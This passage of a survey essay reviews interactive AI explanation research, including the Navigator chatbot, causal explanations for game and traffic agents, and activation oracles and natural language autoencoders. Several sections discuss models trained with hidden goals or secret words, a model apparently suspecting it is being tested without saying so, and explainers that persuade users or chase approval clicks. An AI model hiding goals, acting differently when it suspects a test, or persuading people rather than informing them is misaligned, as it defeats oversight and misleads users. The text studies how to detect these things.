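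The researchers call such explanations *leaky*. They leave out how they were produced, and readers who want to know more fill the gap with assumptions. Further explanations did not reliably help. One participant who saw several charts side by side took their apparent agreement as confirmation of a misreading. A chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question had the same weakness, because it never told people why the first explanation could not answer their question.

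The Navigator is a chatbot that does tell them. It has a knowledge base with an entry for each explanation method, covering its purpose, how it works and which conclusions it can't support. When a user asks something, the program:

1. identifies what she wants to know;
2. checks this against the entry for the explanation on her screen;
3. if the two don't match, tells her why that explanation can't answer the question;
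4. shows her one that can, and says why it is suitable.

This is a limited form of user modelling. The program uses a question as a clue to how the user is interpreting the current explanation, but doesn't build a profile of her.

In an online study, 316 people saw either feature attributions or response curves, which plot how one applicant's score would change as a single input varied. One group received only the explanation and a short note on what it conveys. A second group could question a version of the Navigator that stopped after the third step, and the last group could question the full version. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Four questions were within the explanation's scope, and the correct answer to the other six was "cannot tell from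 this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, within scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature attribution, beyond scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves, beyond scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

For response curves, the full Navigator also raised accuracy on questions within scope by 13.4 percentage points, so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything, which would have lowered their scores on these questions. The size of the benefit is less certain, because some of the paper's overall scores do not match its separate scores. For feature attribution with the full Navigator, the figures in the table imply an overall score of about 72 per cent, but the paper reports 76.

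The study also doesn't show whether people needed a conversation. The researchers had written the common misreadings from their interviews into the knowledge base, and the test covered mostly the same misreadings. No group received warnings about them as a printed list. The researchers expect a full list of limits to overload readers, which is plausible for a method with dozens of assumptions but less plausible for the few misreadings in this test. The chatbot groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the other groups.

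### The case for agentic interpretability

The Navigator waits for a question. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want a language model to take the lead in helping people understand it. They contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, which opens up a network and examines its parts. A method counts as agentic if it meets three conditions:

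- **Proactive assistance.** The model offers clarifications and suggests what to explore, without waiting for the user to ask.
- **Multi-turn interaction.** Understanding develops over an extended conversation.
- **Mutual mental models.** The model represents what the user knows and misunderstands, and the user comes to understand the model better.

The argument for the last condition is that an explainer who knows nothing about the user has to either guess what she needs or say everything. This can work for simple ideas, but for complex ones the user would have to keep repeating what she doesn't know. Kim and colleagues also value human understanding for its own sake, and fear that people will otherwise fall behind as models improve.

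These examples of explainers that adapt to the user are mostly proposals. A model trained on the whole history of a software project, including failed experiments and the developers' discussions, could point out patterns that a particular developer has overlooked. A chess program could teach grandmasters ideas that no human has had. It would work out which ideas were just beyond a player's ability, set puzzles to match and answer questions. The idea builds on a study in which grandmasters learned new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. In "open-model surgery", researchers would talk to a model while switching off or amplifying parts of its network, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain operations. The model would have to explain the resulting changes in its behaviour.

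Kim and colleagues concede that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete explanation and may miss important behaviour. They therefore consider inspective methods better suited to high-stakes uses, such as checking a model for hidden goals. They also say that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people successfully. In 2025 they thought that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that this gave people time to catch up. They add that long questioning might still expose a deceptive model, since it would have to keep its story consistent. Surgery, they say, would make consistency harder to maintain by letting researchers compare the model's statements with its internal states. Researchers would need a way to read those states without relying on what the model says.

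An honest model can also mislead users. Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, and hope that users can work with a model to find the reasons by trying examples. The failed self-explanations described earlier suggest that most of what users learn would have to come from running the examples rather than from the model's explanations.

Kim and colleagues propose measuring success by asking people to predict what the model will do with new inputs. Where nobody can look up the right answer, they would test whether people get better at a task, such as winning chess games.

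### No two conversations are alike

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly about systems in which several AI agents work together, gives reproducibility as its main objection to explainers that adapt to the user. The user's questions become part of the procedure that produces the explanation, so the result depends on the path of the conversation. This makes it hard to repeat a study, compare two methods fairly or tell which part of a conversation had an effect. If a user could ask any of five questions at each of six turns, there would be 15,625 possible paths, and the model might word its answers differently on each. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same problem and describe the human as "entangled" in the method.

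The objection is strongest when someone treats a single conversation as evidence about a model. If two auditors question the bank's system and get different accounts of how it treats income, neither conversation shows who is right. Each auditor would have to turn the account into a claim that others can check by running the software. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end of a conversation, like the minutes of a meeting, which people could share and dispute. A summary makes checking easier, but it also needs to be checked because the same model wrote it.

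The objection is weaker against the claim that an adaptive explainer helps people on average. Researchers can test this without reproducing any conversation. They can assign people to explainers at random, test everyone on the same new cases and repeat the experiment with other people. To find out whether adaptation itself helps, they could give each participant's conversation to a second person as a fixed text. Both would receive the same information, but the explainer would have adapted it only to the first. If the original participants did no better than the readers, the benefit would come from the content or the extra time.

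Simulated users make repeated testing easier, and Kim and colleagues recommend using language models as simulated users during development. But in Hong and Roth's study, language models often made different predictions from human readers. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) observed how people reasoned from feature attributions, built a model of those strategies and checked it against people's actual decisions. Without such a check, an explainer may score well by adapting to behaviour that real users don't show.

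### Informing, pleasing and persuading

An explainer that can predict what will help a listener understand can also predict what will make her agree. In the formal account of speaker and listener, the speaker chooses the message with the highest payoff for the listener. If a designer substitutes the bank's payoff, the same calculation selects the message that best suits the bank, and every sentence could still be true. For example, if the explainer learns that large figures discourage an applicant, it might tell her that she would have been approved with an income of 100,000 and not mention that savings of 30,000 would also have been enough.

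Some researchers have proposed something close to this without ill intent. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (2019) says that an interactive explainer must continuously estimate the user's beliefs and feelings about a decision and predict how each statement will affect their attitude towards it. An explainer could use these predictions to clear up a misunderstanding or to talk the user out of a justified complaint.

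An explainer can persuade users without anyone intending it to. In the Quarto program, an approving click raises the estimate of the user's understanding, and the program selects moves predicted to raise this estimate. A user who clicks the smiley to finish sooner is therefore counted as having understood. If developers trained an explainer on such clicks, it could learn to produce approval without understanding.

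Satisfaction ratings can't show whether an explainer is persuading users instead of helping them understand. Neither can a study in which the system is always right, because agreeing is then the correct response. Researchers need to include faulty decisions, as He and colleagues did when they found overreliance among people who could converse freely with a language-model agent. In the bank example, the test should include some refusals that follow the bank's rule correctly and others based on a wrong savings figure. Applicants who understand the explanation should challenge more of the faulty refusals and fewer of the sound ones. If they challenge fewer of both, the explainer is persuading them. Running the same explainer with its user model switched off would show whether the adaptation causes this.

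### The manner of an explanation

*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) argues that timing, tone, persona and conversation history are part of an explanation, but that researchers have mostly studied its content. In one scenario, a health app advises a 72-year-old woman to raise an issue with her doctor. When she asks why, the app replies with blood pressure averages and an adherence score. The answer is accurate, but it confuses her, and she doesn't mention the issue at her next appointment. In another, an AI tutor gives a student the same correct explanation three times, although her repeated mistakes show that she has misunderstood something else.

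Both cases favour adapting the manner to the person, but manner can also affect trust when the content stays the same. Mathur and Desai ask whether people would understand, trust or challenge an explanation differently if it came from a warm, cooperative agent or from an authoritative, direct one. They leave the question open and report no experiment on it. An experiment would have to vary only the manner and include both right and wrong decisions by the system. If the warm version raised trust equally for both, the extra trust would be unrelated to whether the decisions were right.

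A conversation's history can also make an explanation seem more credible than it is. In Mathur and Desai's last scenario, a man tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors and is travelling with a child. The assistant recommends a destination and, when he asks why, replies that it prioritized family-friendly parks because of what he had said. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether his preferences shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant only cited them afterwards to justify it. A researcher could test this by rerunning the conversation many times without the child and the outdoors, and checking whether the assistant still recommends the same place. Asking the man how much he trusts the answer would not settle the question.

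## Connecting dialogue to a causal model or to model internals

Dialogue can tailor an answer to the person asking, but the answer may still be false. Language models answer follow-up questions fluently whether or not the answers are correct, and their accounts of their own decisions are often unfaithful. TalkToModel avoided this problem by running the classifier and reporting the result. This method works when a user wants to know what the software would do with an altered form, but not when the answer depends on how other drivers would have reacted, how hard the loan applicant would find it to save, or what a network computed on the way to its output.

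Researchers have tried three other sources of facts for questions like these. One is a causal model or simulator of the system's surroundings. Another is the user, who can say how burdensome different actions would be for her. The last is a second language model, trained to answer questions about the first one's activations.

### Why a game-playing agent acted

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain the behavior of agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Their main example is an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies, in a simplified version with nine variables and four actions. The researchers draw a causal graph of the game and label each arrow with an action. As the agent trains, another program uses the agent's experience to estimate an equation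 for each arrow.

When a user asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks, the program follows the chain of effects from each action to the agent's goals and reports where the two chains differ. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot and the ideal number in the model is three, so the program outputs that the agent needs more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. When a chain is long, the program leaves out the middle steps.

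In an experiment, 120 people watched clips of the game, chose "why" and "why not" questions, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They got two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16. People given causal explanations averaged 10.90, compared with 8.97 for those told only which variables were relevant and 8.53 for those given no explanation. Both differences were significant, but trust in the agent did not differ significantly.

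The equations describe the game, not the network that chooses the actions, so the explanations depend on the assumption that the agent takes the action that best suits its situation. Madumal and colleagues tested this assumption by using the equations to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right about 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft II but only 57 per cent for a simulated two-legged walker. When the assumption fails, the program gives a sensible justification for an action that had a different cause.

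*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the method for needing a hand-made causal model and describes later systems that learn the graph as well. The method also allowed little conversation, since participants chose from questions with prepared answers. In *Explainable Agency in Intelligent Agents*, Madumal (2019) planned to combine such causal models with the dialogue protocol he and his colleagues had tested on players of *Ticket to Ride*.

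### Simulated traffic as a source of causes

A fixed causal graph is hard to draw for traffic, where the cars that matter change from moment to moment. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced the graph with a simulator. Suppose a car cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, their system, CEMA, does the following:

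1. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 ways the traffic could have developed from there, drawing the other drivers' behaviour from estimated probabilities.
3. It compares the simulations in which the self-driving car changed lanes with those in which it did not.

CEMA finds the purpose of the lane change by comparing average outcomes, such as travel time and collisions, between the two groups. It finds what prompted the change by fitting a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from the other cars' behaviour, then picking out the features with the most weight. The passenger first hears that changing lanes saves time. If she asks why, she hears that the other car is slower, and if she asks again, that it is about to brake and turn right.

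In four traffic scenarios, CEMA's answers agreed with explanations written by experts, and they still agreed when the researchers increased the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20. Making the predictions about other drivers more random also had little effect. This shows that the method tolerates noise, but not that it tolerates a simulator that is consistently wrong about how people drive. Because the method relies on correlations across simulations, it cannot easily separate features that nearly always occur together, such as braking and turning right.

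In a survey of 200 people, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the best ones written by other participants, and their trust in self-driving cars rose slightly after they read explanations. The survey didn't test whether they could spot a wrong explanation. The researchers also translated every question into the program's format by hand. In *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, Gyevnar (2024) acknowledges that he did not sufficiently address language processing or the problem of matching people's trust to what the system can do.

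### A language model that questions the simulator

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, gave the language work to a language model. Their system, AXIS, lets the model decide what to simulate. In one of their scenarios, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0, the self-driving car, and slows down to leave the road. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane, while vehicle 2 waits at a junction. A user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes, and AXIS proceeds as follows:

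1. **Description.** A program describes the recorded traffic in words and numbers, including each vehicle's manoeuvres and when they began and ended. The language model receives this with the user's question.
2. **Query.** The model chooses one of four commands. It can add a vehicle, remove one, make one carry out a different manoeuvre from a given moment, or look up what one was doing. It might ask what would have happened if vehicle 1 had stayed in its lane.
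3. **Simulation.** The simulator goes back to that moment, makes vehicle 1 stay in its lane and lets planning software drive the other vehicles.
4. **Interim explanation.** The program puts the new movements and outcomes into words, and the language model uses them to write a provisional explanation.
5. **Repeat or stop.** The model asks another query or declares that it is done. After ten rounds at most, it writes a final explanation based on everything it has learned.

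One model, DeepSeek-R1, cited two such tests in its explanation of this scenario. Vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when vehicle 1 could not make its manoeuvre, and also when vehicle 1 was removed. Each test is an intervention on a single vehicle, so it gives more direct evidence of a cause than CEMA's correlations do.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on 22 questions about ten scenarios. Two scenarios included a driver who behaved irrationally, and three included a vehicle hidden from view. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to pick the vehicle's goal and next action from four options each. The table shows the results with and without the simulator.

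| Model | Correctness | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS because the researchers scored the explanations from all rounds and reported the best one, chosen using the same judge's ratings of correctness and quality. They did not use the judge's predictions to choose it, so the predictions are fairer evidence, but more mixed. Predictions of goals improved for four models, while predictions of actions improved for two and got worse for three. There were only 22 questions, so a change of 14 percentage points amounts to three answers. Without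 an explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56 per cent of goals and 53 per cent of actions.

A correct simulation can also lead to a poor explanation. In later rounds, Llama sometimes removed a vehicle it had not yet queried, then based its new explanation on that result alone, and its scores dropped. CEMA avoids this risk by using fixed grammatical rules to turn its results into sentences, but its answers are less flexible. AXIS holds its conversation with the simulator, while the person asks one question and receives one answer. Nobody has yet tested those answers on people.

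### Asking the applicant what a change would cost her

No simulator can tell the bank whether the applicant would find it harder to earn more or to save more. De Toni and Viappiani estimate this from the choices people make between possible plans. They calculate the cost to a person of changing input *k* as

cost = *w*<sub>*k*</sub> × |change in *k*| + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*jk*</sub> × *s*<sub>*j*</sub>

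The weight *w*<sub>*k*</sub> measures how hard she finds it to change this input. The sum covers other inputs, with current values *s*<sub>*j*</sub>, that make the change easier or harder. For example, a degree may make it easier to get a raise, so a plan that includes both can be easier if the degree comes first.

The graph behind this formula links the costs of actions, not the inputs. De Toni and Viappiani assume that an action changes only the input it targets, and they note that their graph can't be used to compute interventions or counterfactuals. The bank could advise the loan applicant by combining De Toni and Viappiani's questions with a causal model of how her savings depend on her income.

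Suppose every applicant needs one point of effort to earn an extra 1,000. Saving an extra 1,000 takes one point for half of them and four for the other half, and the bank doesn't know which half this applicant belongs to. According to the savings equation, she can get the loan with a raise of 10,000, which takes 10 points, or with an extra 5,000 in savings, which takes 5 or 20 points. Saving takes 12.5 points on average, so without asking her, the bank would recommend the raise.

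The bank instead shows her both plans, and she picks saving. People don't always choose the plan that is easier for them, so the bank assumes the chance of picking a plan is proportional to exp(−0.2 × cost). An applicant who finds saving easy would then pick it 73 per cent of the time, and one who finds it hard 12 per cent. Her choice raises the probability that she finds saving easy from 50 to 86 per cent and lowers the expected cost of saving to about 7 points, so the bank now recommends saving.

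Without the savings equation, the bank would think she needed a raise of 25,000, at a cost of 25 points. Saving would then look better for every applicant, so the bank would recommend it whatever they answered. Applicants who find saving hard would get a plan that costs them twice as much as the raise they actually need.

De Toni and Viappiani tested their method on simulated users with records about income and credit. A plan based on average preferences instead of the user's own has some avoidable cost. Asking ten questions removed 55 to 91 per cent of this avoidable cost, depending on the data, the number of plans on offer and how consistently the users chose. When the researchers deleted half the links from the cost graph, average costs rose by about 20 per cent on the income data and 10 per cent on the credit data, but the method still found a successful plan for almost the same share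 of users. Tests with real applicants are hard to arrange because participants would have to feel that a machine had treated them unfairly about something important to them.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

If the bank makes its decisions with a language model, the applicant or an auditor may want to know what that model was computing. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. The copy, called an activation oracle, receives a question along with some placeholder symbols. At an early layer, the researchers add the original's activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders:

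*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *v* is the activation from the original model, *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales *v* to the same length as *h*, so activations from different layers have a similar influence.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, it answers questions about hidden instructions given to the original model, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, which needs no human labelling, it predicts the words just before or after the place the activations came from.

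The researchers then tested the oracles on models given extra training to hide something. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined activations. On a task with hidden instructions, the gap was smaller, at 59 to 52 per cent. The oracles performed best on three of four tasks, although they had not been trained on activations from models with this extra training.

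An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the text given to the original model. To rule this out, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people, then took activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for three open-weight models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The oracles therefore recovered some information that wasn't in the text, but the models themselves answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these facts correctly, so asking them directly would have worked much better.

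### Descriptions that must survive a round trip

An oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know. Nobody has a list of correct answers about what a network is computing, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a training method that doesn't need one. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a description in English. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction *ĥ* close to the original *h*, by reducing the squared distance

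‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), researchers then judge the pair by how much of the variation in activations its reconstructions capture.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested the method in an auditing game. It had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with the autoencoder but no access to the training data identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools.

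Anthropic also used the descriptions to look for suspicions that Claude did not voice. In one safety test, a description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26 per cent of problems in a popular programming benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. This contrast shows that the descriptions depend on something in the activations, but not that Claude had the suspicion, because the copy that writes the descriptions might recover the gist of an artificial-looking text and itself conclude that the text is a test.

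### Vague, invented and second-hand answers

Anthropic raised the same concern about activation oracles. Suppose a model represents several clues that a user is Irish but does not represent the conclusion that she is. An oracle could infer this from the clues and report it as if the model had already inferred it. Karvonen and colleagues also say that their oracles often guess wrongly, and that they answer even when they have little evidence because they are not trained to express uncertainty.

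Natural language autoencoders also produce false descriptions. In one of Anthropic's examples, a description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that the text did not contain. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of such false claims does not fall with training. This is partly because training rewards a description if the second copy can reconstruct the activation from it, so a false sentence doesn't lower the reward if that copy ignores it or gets useful information from it anyway. A mention of a white jacket might, for instance, indicate that the text is about clothes.

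In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to fix three problems that earlier users of activation oracles had reported: the oracles invented details, gave answers too vague to be wrong, and might be answering from reconstructed text. The researchers thought the original training questions were partly to blame, because the oracle had to guess when the activations did not contain the answers, which was often the case.

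The most important of their four changes was a new set of questions. To create them, another language model splits a model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first but might be answerable from the activations. The other changes were to use activations from five neighbouring layers, train on text that the original model had written, and add the activations more strongly.

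| Measure (higher is better) | Original recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Overall benchmark score, where 0 is chance | 0.244 | 0.435 |
| Avoiding invented details | 68.8% | 84.6% |
| Giving specific answers, where 0 is chance | 0.076 | 0.205 |

Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial, and say the oracles still frequently invent things. Asking the same question several times helps, though it can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47 per cent of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight out of ten attempts agreed, 94 per cent of accepted answers were right, but they discarded about four-fifths of the cases.

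Bauer and colleagues also dispute the criticism, based on earlier tests, that oracles are close to chance at detecting when a model is merely agreeing with its user. They found that the original oracle was right only half the time because it usually answered "no" to such questions. But when they compared a random case where "yes" was correct with a random case where "no" was correct, the oracle gave "yes" a higher score in the first case 83 per cent of the time.

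The objection about reconstructed text is harder to dismiss. In an early trial, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. This model did about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. If the result holds up, someone who already has the text would gain little from an oracle, but could still use one to test whether a particular activation contains a piece of information.

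The newest work on autoencoders also suggests that they need separate tests of accuracy. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether autoencoders could reveal a model's hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled the model, and detect a fact the model had made up without disclosing it. Using activations from several layers and positions, along with other changes, improved the results and reduced false claims. Performance rose on every test early in training but later fell on some.

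### When the source of the answer is wrong

The following table compares what supports an answer from each source and how someone might discover a mistake.

| Source | What supports the answer | Result of an error | How someone could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A rerun with one thing changed | An accurate report of events that would not have happened | Compare the simulator with recorded traffic |
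| User's choices and the savings equation | Her own preferences and an estimate of how people save | Advice that is needlessly hard, or a second refusal | Ask her whether the predicted savings are realistic |
| Activation oracle | Its record on questions with known answers | A plausible but false statement | Check claims about the text, and test claims about the computation by experiment |
| Natural language autoencoder | A good reconstruction of the activation | A description that is partly or wholly false | The same checks as for an oracle |

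One of the AXIS scenarios shows how a simulator could mislead. Vehicle 1 slows down as if to turn left, so the self-driving car pulls out, but vehicle 1 speeds up again and the two collide. A simulator that assumed rational drivers would tend to repeat the car's mistake. If the scenario were simulated again with the car behaving the same way, the simulator might report a safe turn. A passenger couldn't tell from the explanation alone that this was wrong, but an investigator could, because AXIS's queries are explicit commands that she can run again, and she can compare the simulated drivers with real ones.

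The loan applicant is better placed to catch a mistake, because she knows more about her own habits than the bank does. If the bank tells her only that a raise of 10,000 will be enough, she has nothing to check. If it adds that it expects her savings to reach 28,000, she can reply that she would save less, and the bank can correct its equation and its advice. Her answers can therefore improve the causal model as well as the estimate of her preferences.

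Nobody has comparable knowledge of a network's activations. Readers can check a claim about a white jacket against the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them with independent methods.

### Checking an oracle by changing the activations

One independent method is to intervene on the activations. Suppose the bank's language model refuses the applicant, and an oracle says that her address counted against her. An auditor can prepare a second file that differs only in the address and ends with the same standard sentence. She then runs two tests on the activations at that final sentence:

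1. **Does the oracle's answer depend on the activations?** She gives the oracle the activations from each file in turn. The words at that point are identical, so if the oracle says the same about both addresses, it is probably guessing.
2. **Does the decision depend on them?** She runs the bank's model on the applicant's file but patches in the activations from the second file. If the refusal becomes an approval, information about the address at that point affects the decision.

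She should repeat both tests with many applicants and compare the results with those from swaps between files that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a reference number. If the oracle's answer changes but the decision does not, the model probably represents the address in those activations but does not use it at that point. It may still use the address elsewhere, so she would have to patch other layers and positions before concluding that the address played no part in the decision.

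Some claims have no matching detail in the input to change. For example, no single word makes a model suspect that it is being tested. A natural language autoencoder could help here, because its second half turns descriptions back into activations. A researcher could delete the suspicion from the description, reconstruct an activation from each version, and add the difference to the original activation:

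*h*′ = *h* + *R*(edited description) − *R*(original description)

where *R* is the reconstruction. If the model then behaves differently in the safety test, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the edit has altered something that matters to its behaviour. As with parasite features, however, the edit might work through a direction that the model doesn't normally use, so the researcher should also ablate that direction in unedited runs.

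Even then, "suspicion" might be the wrong word for what the edit changed, because two quite different pairs of descriptions could produce the same difference in activations, and so the same change in behaviour. To test whether the word is right, the researcher would have to predict what else the edit should do. If it removes a suspicion of being tested, it should also change the model's behaviour in other artificial-looking tests, and have little effect in ordinary conversations where the model has nothing to suspect.
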